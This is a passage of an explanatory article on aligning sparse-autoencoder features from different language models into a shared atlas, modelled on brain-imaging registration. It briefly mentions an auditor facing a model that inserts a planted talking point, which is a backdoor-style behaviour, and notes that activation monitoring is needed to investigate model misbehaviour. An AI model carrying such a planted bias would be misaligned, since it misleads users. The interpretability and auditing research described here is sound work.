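# Registering sparse-autoencoder features across AI models to a shared atlas, as brain imaging registers individual brains

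## What is being registered, and how brain imaging does it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and the last layer predicts the next word or word fragment. Interpretability is the field that studies what those numbers represent. Since 2023, one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a smaller network that rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. A feature is one of these directions, together with the rule for when and how strongly it is active. Many features respond to something a person can name. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives several examples, including a feature for percent signs and another for adverbs of frequency such as "often".

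Each SAE produces its own list of features in an arbitrary order, and each model needs its own SAE. A finding about feature 12,314 on one list therefore has no bearing on feature 12,314 on another. Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they began comparing scans of different people, because no two brains have the same size or folds. They solved much of it with registration, which means finding a map from each brain to a common reference frame. Registration could similarly map features from many SAEs and many models into one frame. Researchers could then create an atlas of features by labeling the frame once and recording which features appear where.

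### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. The values a network computes in this way are its activations, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations at one chosen place in the network as its input. The length of the residual vector is the model's width. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) studies five models with widths of 3,584 or 4,096.

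Researchers found that many neurons, the units inside each layer, are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, with some overlap between the directions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe the problem in these terms. They present dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as a way to expand polysemantic neurons into components that come closer to having one meaning each.

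An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the input. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, write the common TopK version as

$$\hat{x} = W_{\rm dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\rm enc}(x-b)+b_{\rm lat})\big)+b.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. Each row of $W_{\rm enc}$ is an encoder row, which determines how strongly one feature responds to the input. ReLU replaces negative responses with zero, and TopK, the sparsity rule, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The resulting list of strengths, mostly zeros, is the code. Each column of $W_{\rm dec}$ is a decoder direction, the vector that a feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts the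 matrices and offsets together to make the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small relative to $\|x\|^2$, with a minor extra term that discourages features from becoming permanently inactive. Ognev and colleagues also rescale every decoder direction to length one at each step, so that a feature's strength appears only in the code. Other designs use a different sparsity rule, such as a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and many papers call a feature a "latent". The full set of decoder directions is the SAE's dictionary, and the network whose activations it describes is the host model.

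As a toy example, suppose a host has width two and its dictionary has four features with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the offsets are zero and $k$ is one. For the activation $x = (3, 5)$, the four responses are 3, 5, 5.8 and 0.6. TopK keeps only the third, so the code is (0, 0, 5.8, 0) and the reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). The squared error is 0.36 against a squared length of 34, a loss of about one per cent. The example also shows superposition. Four directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another in two dimensions, so an input exactly along the third direction also produces responses from the first and second features, which TopK discards.

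Real dictionaries are much larger and sparser than the toy one, and they reconstruct activations less exactly. In the main experiments of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), each SAE has 16,384 features, of which 64 may be active at a time. Researchers usually report the share of the variation in activations that a reconstruction captures, called the explained variance (FVE), or the share it misses, called the unexplained variance (FVU). For SAEs trained separately on four models of about a billion parameters each, Ognev and colleagues report a mean explained variance of 0.831. The features therefore miss about a sixth of the variation in those models' activations on average, and an atlas built from such dictionaries would miss it too.

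If the second and third features of the toy dictionary swap places, each keeping its encoder row and decoder direction, the code for the same input becomes (0, 5.8, 0, 0) and the reconstruction does not change. Paulo and Belrose use this shuffling argument to explain why directly comparing two SAEs' weights is useless. The shuffled SAE computes the same function with the same features, though its weights may look very different. The training loss does not depend on a feature's position in the list. That position depends on the random start of the training run, which is determined by a number called the seed.

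Labels attach to positions, so they do not carry over either. To label a feature, researchers typically collect the passages on which it is most active, have a language model write a description, and test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new passages. Paulo and Belrose test each description on 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 where it is not. Their descriptions for dictionaries of about 32,000 features scored an average of 0.72 on a scale from zero to one. A label of that quality is a working hypothesis about the concept behind a feature, and Wu and Che treat their labels that way. Each new host model needs its own SAE and a new set of descriptions, and there can be many features to describe. Ognev and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, which has separate dictionaries for each layer and model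 and millions of features in total.

### Two kinds of individual

In brain imaging, an "individual" is a person, but in feature registration the word can mean two different things, and mixing them up causes much confusion.

Several dictionaries may describe one host model. They may differ in their seed, in their number of features or in their sparsity rule, but the network underneath is the same, down to the last weight. When such dictionaries disagree, the disagreement cannot be a fact about differences between networks. It is variation of the instrument, much as two scanners may give slightly different pictures of one head. The variation is large: with the same data in the same order and only the SAE seed changed, Paulo and Belrose found 42 per cent of features shared between two dictionaries for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B. (Other set-ups give higher figures,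 such as the mean reappearance rate of about 0.75 for GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.)

Not all of this variation is necessarily error. A larger dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, and both descriptions can be sound at their own level of detail. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space rather than the single correct list of features.

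The other kind of individual is the host model. Two hosts may share a design and training data and differ only in the seed used to train them. They may also be a small and a large version of one model, or come from different companies, with different data and different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). A difference between hosts may be real; for example, one model may have a feature for chess openings that another lacks.

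Researchers see a host model's features only through an SAE, so any comparison between hosts also includes variation between SAEs. Suppose two SAEs trained on host A share 42 per cent of their features, while an SAE trained on A and one trained on host B share 35 per cent. Only the seven-point difference might be due to the hosts themselves, and even that needs checking against the spread across many seeds. Without the 42 per cent baseline, the 35 per cent figure would suggest that the hosts mostly differ. A study that compares different models lacks this baseline unless it also compares several SAEs trained on one model. The word "seed" is ambiguous in this literature because it can refer to the seed of an SAE or of a host model, which control different kinds of variation.

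The Colin27 brain template averages 27 scans of one man. Averaging repeated scans gives a cleaner picture of his head, but *The New York Head* cautions that a model built on it may be biased because all the scans come from the same person. Similarly, training a hundred SAEs on GPT-2 can show which of its features an SAE finds reliably, but not whether any other model has them.

### How brain imaging built its common frame

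The French neurosurgeon Jean Talairach developed a three-dimensional coordinate system for the brain to assist deep-brain surgery. The atlas he later published with Pierre Tournoux became one of the most influential in the field. It is based on the brain of one 60-year-old woman, which was sliced, photographed and drawn after her death. In *Whole Brain Magnetic Resonance Image Atlases*, Dickie, Shenkin and colleagues (2017) quote the atlas's foreword, which describes the method as "valid with precision only for the brain under consideration". Researchers later used the atlas's coordinates to report the positions of brain activity in thousands of other people.

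They often shared only a convention about orientation. Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues (2008), in *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, explain that a brain is in "Talairach space" if two small landmarks deep inside it, the anterior and posterior commissures, lie on one horizontal line and the midline plane contains that line. This definition doesn't fix the brain's size or shape. The guidelines therefore ask researchers to name the exact template and registration method, especially because different software packages can place the same structure differently even with the same template.

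Researchers at the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) replaced the single brain with an average. *Perspectives on Optimized Transcranial Electrical Stimulation Based on Spatial Electric Field Modeling* (Gomez-Tames and Fernández-Corazza, 2024) describes their method. They scaled each of 250 magnetic resonance scans so that hand-marked landmarks fell on the equivalent positions in the Talairach atlas, then averaged the results. They automatically registered another 55 scans to this average, and the mean of all 305 became the MNI305 template. They later registered 152 further scans to MNI305 to make the MNI152 template.

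For that step they used an affine transformation with nine parameters: three to shift the brain, three to rotate it and three to stretch it, one for each axis. (A full affine transformation also allows shearing.) The same nine numbers apply to every voxel, the small cubes that make up a scan. This transformation can make two brains equally long and wide, but it cannot align their folds, so the average is blurred. *The New York Head* criticizes MNI305 for blurring the anatomical detail that its electrical modelling required.

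Nonlinear registration moves different parts of the brain by different amounts. *CerebrA, registration and manual label correction of Mindboggle-101 atlas for MNI-ICBM152 template* describes the procedure behind the 2009 version of the MNI template. The procedure first corrects each scan for uneven brightness, rescales its intensities to run from 0 to 100 and applies the nine-parameter registration. It then warps the scans locally over repeated rounds, in ever smaller steps, until the result stops changing. Much of the work is making the scans comparable before fine alignment, and activations from different models need similar preparation because their scales also differ.

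A template is a reference image with coordinates. *Magnetoencephalography Atlas Viewer for Dipole Localization and Viewing* points out that templates lack anatomical labels, so researchers add an atlas to supply them. To name the regions in a patient's scan, software computes the transformation from the scan to the template, then applies its inverse to map the atlas's labelled regions onto the scan. Labels can end up in the wrong place when they are transferred. To make CerebrA, researchers registered an existing labelled atlas to the MNI template and then corrected the labels by hand. Dickie and colleagues note that many papers use "atlas" and "template" as synonyms. The distinction is worth keeping for features, because a set of matched features can serve as a template before anyone has described any of them.

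A template reflects the people whose scans were used to make it. Of the 305 people in MNI305, 239 were men, and the mean age was 23. Dickie and colleagues reviewed 66 whole-brain atlases and found few that included many subjects between 5 and 18 or over 60. They warn that a template made from young adults can distort older brains when software stretches them to fit. For features, the counterpart of these subjects is the panel, the group of host models from which the atlas is built. An atlas built from mid-sized chat models may well misdescribe a very large model, or one trained mainly on computer code.

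Even after careful anatomical alignment, the same brain coordinate may serve different functions in two people. *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* stresses that this variability remains after normalization to a template, although group studies generally assume it does not. In *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) attribute it to each brain encoding shared information in its own fine-scale layout. Their solution, hyperalignment, matches people by their patterns of response to the same stimuli.

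### What corresponds to what

The terms of the two fields line up as follows.

| Brain imaging | Networks and features | Where the parallel weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Host model | A researcher can copy a host exactly and rerun it at will |
| Second scan of the same subject | Second SAE on the same host | Two scans show the same structures; two SAEs may list different features |
| Voxel | One entry of the activation vector | Voxels have neighbours; the order of the entries carries no meaning |
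| Coordinate in the template | Index of a feature in the common frame | Coordinates measure distance; an index is only a name |
| Stimulus, such as a film | Input text | Models can read far more, but they cut the same text into different tokens |
| Template | Common set of feature indices without descriptions | Imaging averages scans on one grid; models of different width have no common grid |
| Atlas label, such as the name of a region | Description of a feature | Anatomists can inspect tissue; a feature's description is a guess from examples |

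The most serious difference, which the rows for voxels and coordinates don't show, is that two language models share no physical space. Every human brain has a front and a back, and the hippocampus sits in roughly the same place in all of them, so imaging can begin with anatomy and turn to function later. Entry 17 of one model's residual stream has no connection with entry 17 of another's, and the entries have no spatial neighbours, so a smooth warp can't align them. The nearest thing to anatomy is depth. Wu and Che take activations from 60 per cent of the way through each model, assuming that layers at the same relative depth do comparable work. Beyond that rough guide, feature registration has to start with function.

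Differences in width make features even harder to compare across hosts. Two SAEs trained at the same place in one host have decoder directions in the same space, so researchers can measure the angle between a feature in one and a feature in the other. That angle is undefined between a host of width 3,584 and a host of width 4,096. Even if two hosts have the same width, the angle is meaningless until researchers work out how their spaces correspond. The two kinds of individual, SAEs within one host and the hosts themselves, therefore need different methods as well as different interpretations.

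In other respects, models are far easier to study than people. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* estimates its functional alignment from one hour of film per participant, which is a lot of scanning for this field. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs for Pythia on eight billion tokens of text, and any number of models could be run on that same text.

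Researchers can also intervene on a model's features. Wu and Che ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations, steer with it by adding a multiple of its direction, and observe how the output changes. If an atlas pairs features from two models, an experimenter can test whether both have the same effect on behaviour. Imaging researchers have seldom been able to test their correspondences as stringently, because nobody can switch off one finely specified pattern in a volunteer's cortex, show the same film again and compare the results.

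### What an atlas of features would be for

The most obvious reason to want a shared atlas is that it saves work. If a feature of a new model corresponds to an entry that researchers have already described and checked, they can reuse the description. Ognev and colleagues design their system for this reuse. They train one dictionary for several models, freeze it, and add another model by fitting only that model's encoder and decoder, so the existing descriptions still apply.

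Wu and Che have a different user in mind, an auditor who finds that a newly released model refuses requests unevenly across social groups or inserts a planted talking point into its answers. The auditor needs to know whether the cause is common to language models, typical of one family or peculiar to this model, because each case calls for a different repair. A dictionary for the new model alone cannot show which case applies, because it provides no comparison with other models. Wu and Che propose separating a feature's identity, which is established once in the atlas, from its use, which varies from model to model.

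The third purpose is to test the scientific claim of universality, which holds that different networks learn the same features. A registration that worked across many independently trained models would be evidence for some form of it. This purpose is in tension with the other two. Training a dictionary to push models into agreement makes labels easier to reuse, but a test of whether models agree by themselves must avoid that pressure, or at least measure how much of the agreement it produced. Ognev and colleagues state that their experiments establish only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

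The researchers best placed to build a full inventory of features now disagree about whether it is worth the effort. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued the complete decomposition of networks into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites, among other reasons, the need to investigate actual cases of misbehaviour and models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes direct monitoring of activations more urgent. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Both teams were judging where effort would help soonest, not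 whether registration can work. Their judgements weigh more heavily against a decades-long catalogue of every feature than against a modest atlas that saves an auditor some labelling.

Activations can also be described in units other than sparse-autoencoder features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from those words. English descriptions can be compared between models without matching indices, which would avoid much of the registration problem, but the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

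Cammarata makes a more radical challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition itself. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support this view with experiments on a related model. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised that model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

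If neurons are good enough units, the first kind of individual disappears, because a model has one set of neurons and no SAE seed to vary. The second kind remains, and an atlas of neurons would still need a way to match each neuron to its counterpart in another model, because reordering the neurons in a layer, like reordering the features of an SAE, doesn't change what the network computes.

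## Getting comparable activations from different models

AI models have no common anatomy, so registration has to start from a record of how they respond to the same text, just as a brain study can record how people respond to the same film. Researchers run the text through each model and store the activations. They then have to make several more choices to turn those activations into usable pairs, and a bad choice can make similar models look different.

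### The shared text

Most projects use large public collections of web pages. Ognev and colleagues take four million positions from FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational quality, while Wu and Che train on up to 150 million tokens of the broader FineWeb. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) look for differences between models from different developers, using 100 million pairs of activations, half from FineWeb and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots.

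The mixture matters because a feature that is never active on the chosen text cannot enter the atlas. For example, educational web pages seldom contain requests a model should refuse, so a dictionary trained only on them may lack features involved in refusals. Ognev and colleagues also tested whether their models agree only on the kind of text the dictionary was trained on. They measured agreement again on 100,000 positions from Wikipedia and found it essentially unchanged. But Wikipedia is fairly close in style to educational web pages, so the result may not extend to code or chat.

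### Matching positions when tokenizers differ

When two models use different tokenizers, the fifth activation vector from one may belong to a different word than the fifth from the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore match windows of text. Their program reads both token sequences in parallel. When the current tokens decode to the same text, it stores their two activations as a pair and moves on. Otherwise it adds the next token to whichever window has the shorter text until the two windows match, then keeps only the activation at the last token of each. The researchers hope that this activation reflects the whole window.

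Consider the sentence "The unregistered car dates from 1989." and two invented tokenizers:

| Matched text | Tokens in model A | Tokens in model B |
|---|---|---|
| The | The | The |
| unregistered | un, registered | unreg, istered |
| car | car | car |
| dates | dates | dates |
| from | from | from |
| 1989 | 1989 | 198, 9 |
| . | . | . |

At the second word, the program compares "un" with "unreg". Model A's text is shorter, so its window grows to "unregistered". Model B's text is now shorter, so its window grows to match. The program then stores A's activation at "registered" with B's at "istered". For the year, it pairs A's "1989" with B's "9". A's eight tokens and B's nine become seven pairs. If researchers paired tokens by position instead, A's full stop would go with B's "9", and later pairs would stay misaligned until another split corrected the count.

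Ognev and colleagues adapt the algorithm to four models by repeatedly lengthening whichever window has the shortest text until all four match. They ignore case and spacing, and they abandon the rest of a chunk if any window exceeds 16 tokens. When they reran the alignment of their four million positions, 93 per cent of windows matched immediately, with one token from each model, and 11,496 of 11,505 chunks aligned to the end. Jiralerspong and Bricken report a similar rate for Llama and Qwen models, with 992 of 1,000 texts aligned.

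The few failures are concentrated in particular kinds of text. Seven of the nine that Ognev and colleagues found involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, because some tokenizers split single characters of those scripts into several pieces. The other two involved 17-digit strings in the identifiers of academic articles. For Llama and Qwen, seven of the eight failures were chat texts, and most contained special characters such as curly quotation marks. An atlas may therefore have little evidence for features specific to such text, even when the overall alignment rate is high.

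Wu and Che instead use character positions, recording which characters each token covers and intersecting these spans across models. Accepting only identical spans would leave five pairs in the example and lose both "unregistered" and "1989", while accepting any overlap would pair A's "registered" with B's "unreg", whose activation B computes before reading the end of the word. Character positions also help when adding a model later. Ognev and colleagues store them for every window, so they can run the new model on the old text, fit its tokens to the existing windows and skip any position it can't cover.

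A cruder option is to pool each passage's activations into a single vector, for instance by averaging over its tokens, so that token boundaries don't matter. Text-embedding models, which are used for tasks such as search, already produce one vector per passage. Pooling could lose important information about SAE features, however. Averaging would probably preserve a feature for medical topics, but it would dilute a feature for percent signs that is active on one token in several hundred.

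Faulty alignment weakens the correlation between the strengths of corresponding features and makes one model's code a poor predictor of the other's activations. It does not affect how well a separately trained SAE reconstructs its own model's activations, because that SAE never uses the paired positions. Real disagreement between models would look the same, so decoding some matched positions and reading the text can help tell the two apart. Ognev and colleagues did this for rare features in their shared dictionary. The 15 positions where feature 8319 is most active are the same in all four models, and they decode to "free" under every tokenizer.

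### Choosing layers that correspond

Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, but recent studies chose different depths. Wu and Che chose 60 per cent after pilot tests of reconstruction and interpretability. Jiralerspong and Bricken used middle layers, for example pairing layer 12 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of a DeepSeek model. Ognev and colleagues used about 85 per cent, which they say they fixed once and did not tune.

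The choice of depth changes the results. In an earlier and smaller version of their experiment, Ognev and colleagues compared activations from 85 per cent of the way through each model with activations from roughly 50 per cent. Cross-reconstruction, the share of variation in one model's activations that they could rebuild from another model's code, averaged 0.652 at the middle depth and 0.602 at the later one. They also measured how well the shared dictionary reconstructed each model from its own code, relative to a separate SAE. This averaged about 0.94 at both depths, so a study that reported only this measure would have missed the effect of depth. Because the researchers changed the depth in all four models together, the comparison cannot show whether 85 per cent of the way through one model corresponds best to 85 per cent of the way through another.

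Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, predicted activity in each visual area of one person's brain from different visual areas of another's. The predictions were most accurate between areas at similar levels of the visual hierarchy. Researchers could do the same for language models by fitting a map between every pair of layers across two models and checking its predictions on new text. This would take more computation than assuming that layers at the same relative depth correspond, but researchers could find bad pairings before building an atlas on them.

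### Putting activations on one scale

Centring subtracts a model's mean activation from each of its vectors. Without it, a large mean can make very different vectors look alike. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A large mean can also make a reconstruction look better than it is, because a dictionary that outputs only the mean already accounts for most of each vector's length. Ognev and colleagues train on an uncentred error but report explained variance around the mean, on which such a dictionary scores zero.

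Activation vectors can differ greatly in scale between models. In Ognev and colleagues' four models, their typical lengths span three orders of magnitude. Suppose one model's vectors have length 1 and another's have length 1,000. If a joint fit simply adds up squared errors, missing 1% of the second model's squared length adds 10,000 to the total error, while missing the first model completely adds only 1. The fit will then largely ignore the first model.

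Researchers correct for scale in several ways:

- Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply each model's activations by one constant, so that the median length is the same for both. This preserves the relative lengths of vectors within a model.
- Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, centres the vectors and rescales each one to length one. This removes every difference in scale, along with any information that the lengths carried.
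- Wu and Che put the correction in the training loss by dividing each model's squared error by the variation in its activations, so the loss is the unexplained variance.

Scaling models' activations to the same average size doesn't guarantee that they influence a shared dictionary equally. Ognev and colleagues' dictionary selects one set of active features for all four models, and models with larger responses have more weight in that selection. With raw activations, Google's Gemma-3 had 93 per cent of the weight. After the researchers scaled every model's inputs to the same root-mean-square size, Gemma had only 7 per cent and Llama had 40. Normalizing each model's responses at every token brought all four to between 23 and 25 per cent. Average reconstruction, relative to separate SAEs, changed little across the three versions, from 0.919 to 0.925 to 0.930. The imbalance was clearer in the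 scores for individual models. With raw activations, Gemma reached 0.956 of its separate SAE's score, while the others reached between 0.90 and 0.92.

A few extreme values within one model can have a similar effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken found Qwen activations up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text. They excluded from the loss any vector more than twice as long as the median of its batch. Other extremes occur in only a few entries of the vector, called massive-activation dimensions, which Wu and Che report are the hardest to reconstruct. In one of their atlases, Qwen had an unexplained variance of 0.53, against 0.38 for OLMo-2. But replacing the original activations with the reconstructions changed Qwen's next-token predictions less, by 0.18 on a standard measure of divergence, against 0.44 for OLMo-2. Unexplained variance alone would therefore have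 ranked the two models in the wrong order for a reader interested in behaviour. A large gap between the two measures is a reason to check for a few dominant dimensions.

### Alignment without shared inputs

Anyone who can run two models can produce as many pairs of activations as needed, but sometimes only stored vectors are available. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker with a leaked database of text embeddings from an unknown model. The attacker wants to translate them into the space of a known model without having embeddings of the same text from both models.

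The vec2vec method learns to translate vectors between models from two unpaired collections. One network learns to translate vectors so that a second network, trained to distinguish translations from the target model's real vectors, cannot tell them apart. Translating a vector into the other space and back must also return it close to where it began. Translation must preserve the similarities between vectors too, so that passages that were close together stay close. The method assumes that the texts come from similar sources and that both models arrange them in nearly the same shape. For one pair of models, removing either the return condition or the similarity condition reduced the share of translations whose nearest vector was the correct one from 91 per cent to zero.

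When the full method was trained on two separate sets of a million passages and had 8,192 candidates to choose from, this share was between 82 and 100 per cent for models built on different base networks. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training text, it ranged from 1 to 60 per cent.

The training also takes a lot of compute and is unreliable. The experiments used about 176 days of GPU time. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy within a fixed training budget, although the runs differed only in their random initialization. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that two models lack a common geometry. Someone with no pairs at all cannot compute this accuracy and needs another way to recognize a good run.

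Dar's method groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches the clusters across models by their pattern of similarities. If a cluster of cooking texts lies near gardening and far from tax law in one model, the program searches the other model for a cluster with similar relations. The matched clusters supply approximate pairs, which the program uses to fit and then refine a linear map. Dar reports that the method equals or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 samples instead of two million, and that it runs on an ordinary processor.

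*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) improves on this approach and applies it to a harder case, aligning image models with language models. On average, 15.4 per cent of candidates were closer to a translated vector than its true match was, where chance would give 50 per cent. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, the figure was 0.06 per cent. The unpaired map finds the right neighbourhood but rarely the exact item, which would be too coarse for an atlas that has to tell neighbouring features apart. The researchers also found that adding even a small number of true pairs, up to 100, could greatly refine the map.

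In brain imaging, missing pairs are a more common problem, because laboratories show their volunteers different pictures. Wang and colleagues convert one person's brain activity into another's without any shared pictures, using picture features taken from the layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network. They first train a decoder to predict these features from the target person's brain activity. They then train a converter from the source person's activity to the target's, so that the decoder can recover the features of the picture the source person saw from the converted activity.

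Among five people, the converted activity matched the target's measured activity about as well as activity from a converter trained on shared pictures, or slightly less well. It was better for decoding picture features, as expected, because the training optimizes for that. Accuracy remained comparable when the two people saw entirely different categories of picture. The method still needs a well-trained decoder for the target person, and each participant in this test supplied 6,000 training samples. It also depends on VGG19. The training does not encourage the converter to preserve parts of a person's brain response that are irrelevant to the features the decoder recovers.

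## Matching features one by one across seeds and dictionary sizes

Once researchers have activations for the same text, the most direct way to register two dictionaries is to look for each feature's counterpart in the other dictionary. This requires a measure of how similar two features are and a rule for pairing features based on that measure. Published percentages of matching features depend heavily on both.

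### Measuring how alike two features are

The decoder cosine compares the vectors that two features add to the reconstruction. For decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ it is

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The encoder cosine applies the same formula to the two encoder rows, so it compares what the features respond to. Researchers can compute both from the SAEs' weights alone, without running any text.

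Activation correlation does need text, because it compares when and how strongly two features are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define it as

$$\rho(i,j)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_i h_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}},$$

where $h_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on a token and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Suppose a feature has strengths (0, 3, 0, 4, 0) on five tokens. Its correlation with a feature whose strengths are (0, 6, 0, 8, 0) is 1, because overall scale doesn't matter. With (0, 3, 0, 0, 4) it is 9/25, or 0.36. Other studies use Pearson's correlation, which first subtracts each feature's average strength. Most SAE features are inactive on nearly all tokens, so the averages are close to zero and the two versions usually give similar numbers.

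Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation correlation can disagree completely. For example, one dictionary might have a feature for percent signs in financial news and another a feature for percent signs in chemistry papers, with both features adding the same direction. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they are never active on the same token, so their correlation is 0. Two features could also be active together in fixed proportion while adding perpendicular directions, giving a cosine of 0 and a correlation of 1. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) creates a mismatch on purpose by shuffling an SAE's encoder rows among its features and leaving the decoder directions in place. Every feature still has a partner in the original SAE with a decoder cosine of 1, though the two may respond to different inputs.

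The measures agree much better in ordinary trained SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that, among pairs of features with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in activation similarity. They therefore used the cosine, which takes less computation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several ways of training dictionaries on the image model CLIP. Matching features by decoder cosine and matching them by activity on 50,000 images ranked the methods in the same order for consistency across seeds.

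Even between hosts of equal width, perfectly matched features can have a low cosine. Suppose an engineer rotated all of a model's residual vectors and adjusted the weights that read and write them, so that the model's outputs stayed the same. A feature with the direction (1, 0) might now have the direction (0, 1). Its cosine with the original would be zero, though it would be active on the same tokens and have the same effect on the output. Separately trained hosts can differ in this way and many others. The rotation doesn't change activation correlation, which uses only the features' strengths on matched tokens. Researchers comparing different hosts therefore rely on activation correlation or first find a map between the spaces.

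### From similarities to pairs

Suppose dictionaries A and B describe the same host and have three features each, with these decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B. For example, A1 and A2 might both match B1 while A3 matches B3, which leaves B2 unmatched. The result also depends on which dictionary the search starts from. Starting from B, B1 and B2 might both match A1, which leaves A2 unmatched.

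The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.85 + 0.88 + 0.75 = 2.48. A1's match is slightly less similar than it could be, but this allows a close match for A2. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares models with a simpler one-to-one rule that repeatedly takes the most similar pair still available. This rule would pair A1 with B1, then A3 with B3, and leave A2 with B2 at a cosine of only 0.20, for a total of 1.85. A study using this rule with a threshold of 0.7 would report that A2 has no counterpart.

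Optimal transport allows partial matches. Each feature has a certain weight, and the method moves all the weight from A to B at the lowest total cost, where moving weight between similar features costs little. Suvorikova and colleagues set a feature's weight to its share of the dictionary's total squared activity, so that busy features count for more. In the example, suppose A1 and B1 each have half of their dictionary's weight and every other feature has a quarter. The cheapest plan sends half of A1's weight to B1 and half to B2, all of A2's weight to B1, and all of A3's to B3. (In practice the researchers add a small penalty that spreads the weight a little more evenly and makes the plan easier to compute.)

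If both dictionaries have the same number of features and every feature has equal weight, optimal transport always has an optimal solution that pairs the features one-to-one. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) uses this property to match neurons one-to-one between layers of equal width, and allows partial matches when the widths differ.

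For two SAEs of equal size on the same host, the choice of matching rule matters less than the example suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching select almost the same features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute, so it is a reasonable default for such pairs.

The criterion for counting a match can make more difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average of each feature's highest cosine, the share of features whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count that also uses the encoder rows. In the example, the average from A's side is 0.84 and all three features pass the threshold. But if Hungarian matching on the encoder rows paired A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, the strict count would be one in three, because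 only A3 would have the same partner in both matchings.

### Two SAEs trained on one model

Paulo and Belrose use the strict criterion. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on encoder cosines and once on decoder cosines, and count a feature as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. They call the rest orphans. Their main SAEs have 32,768 features and describe the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M. (A feedforward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.)

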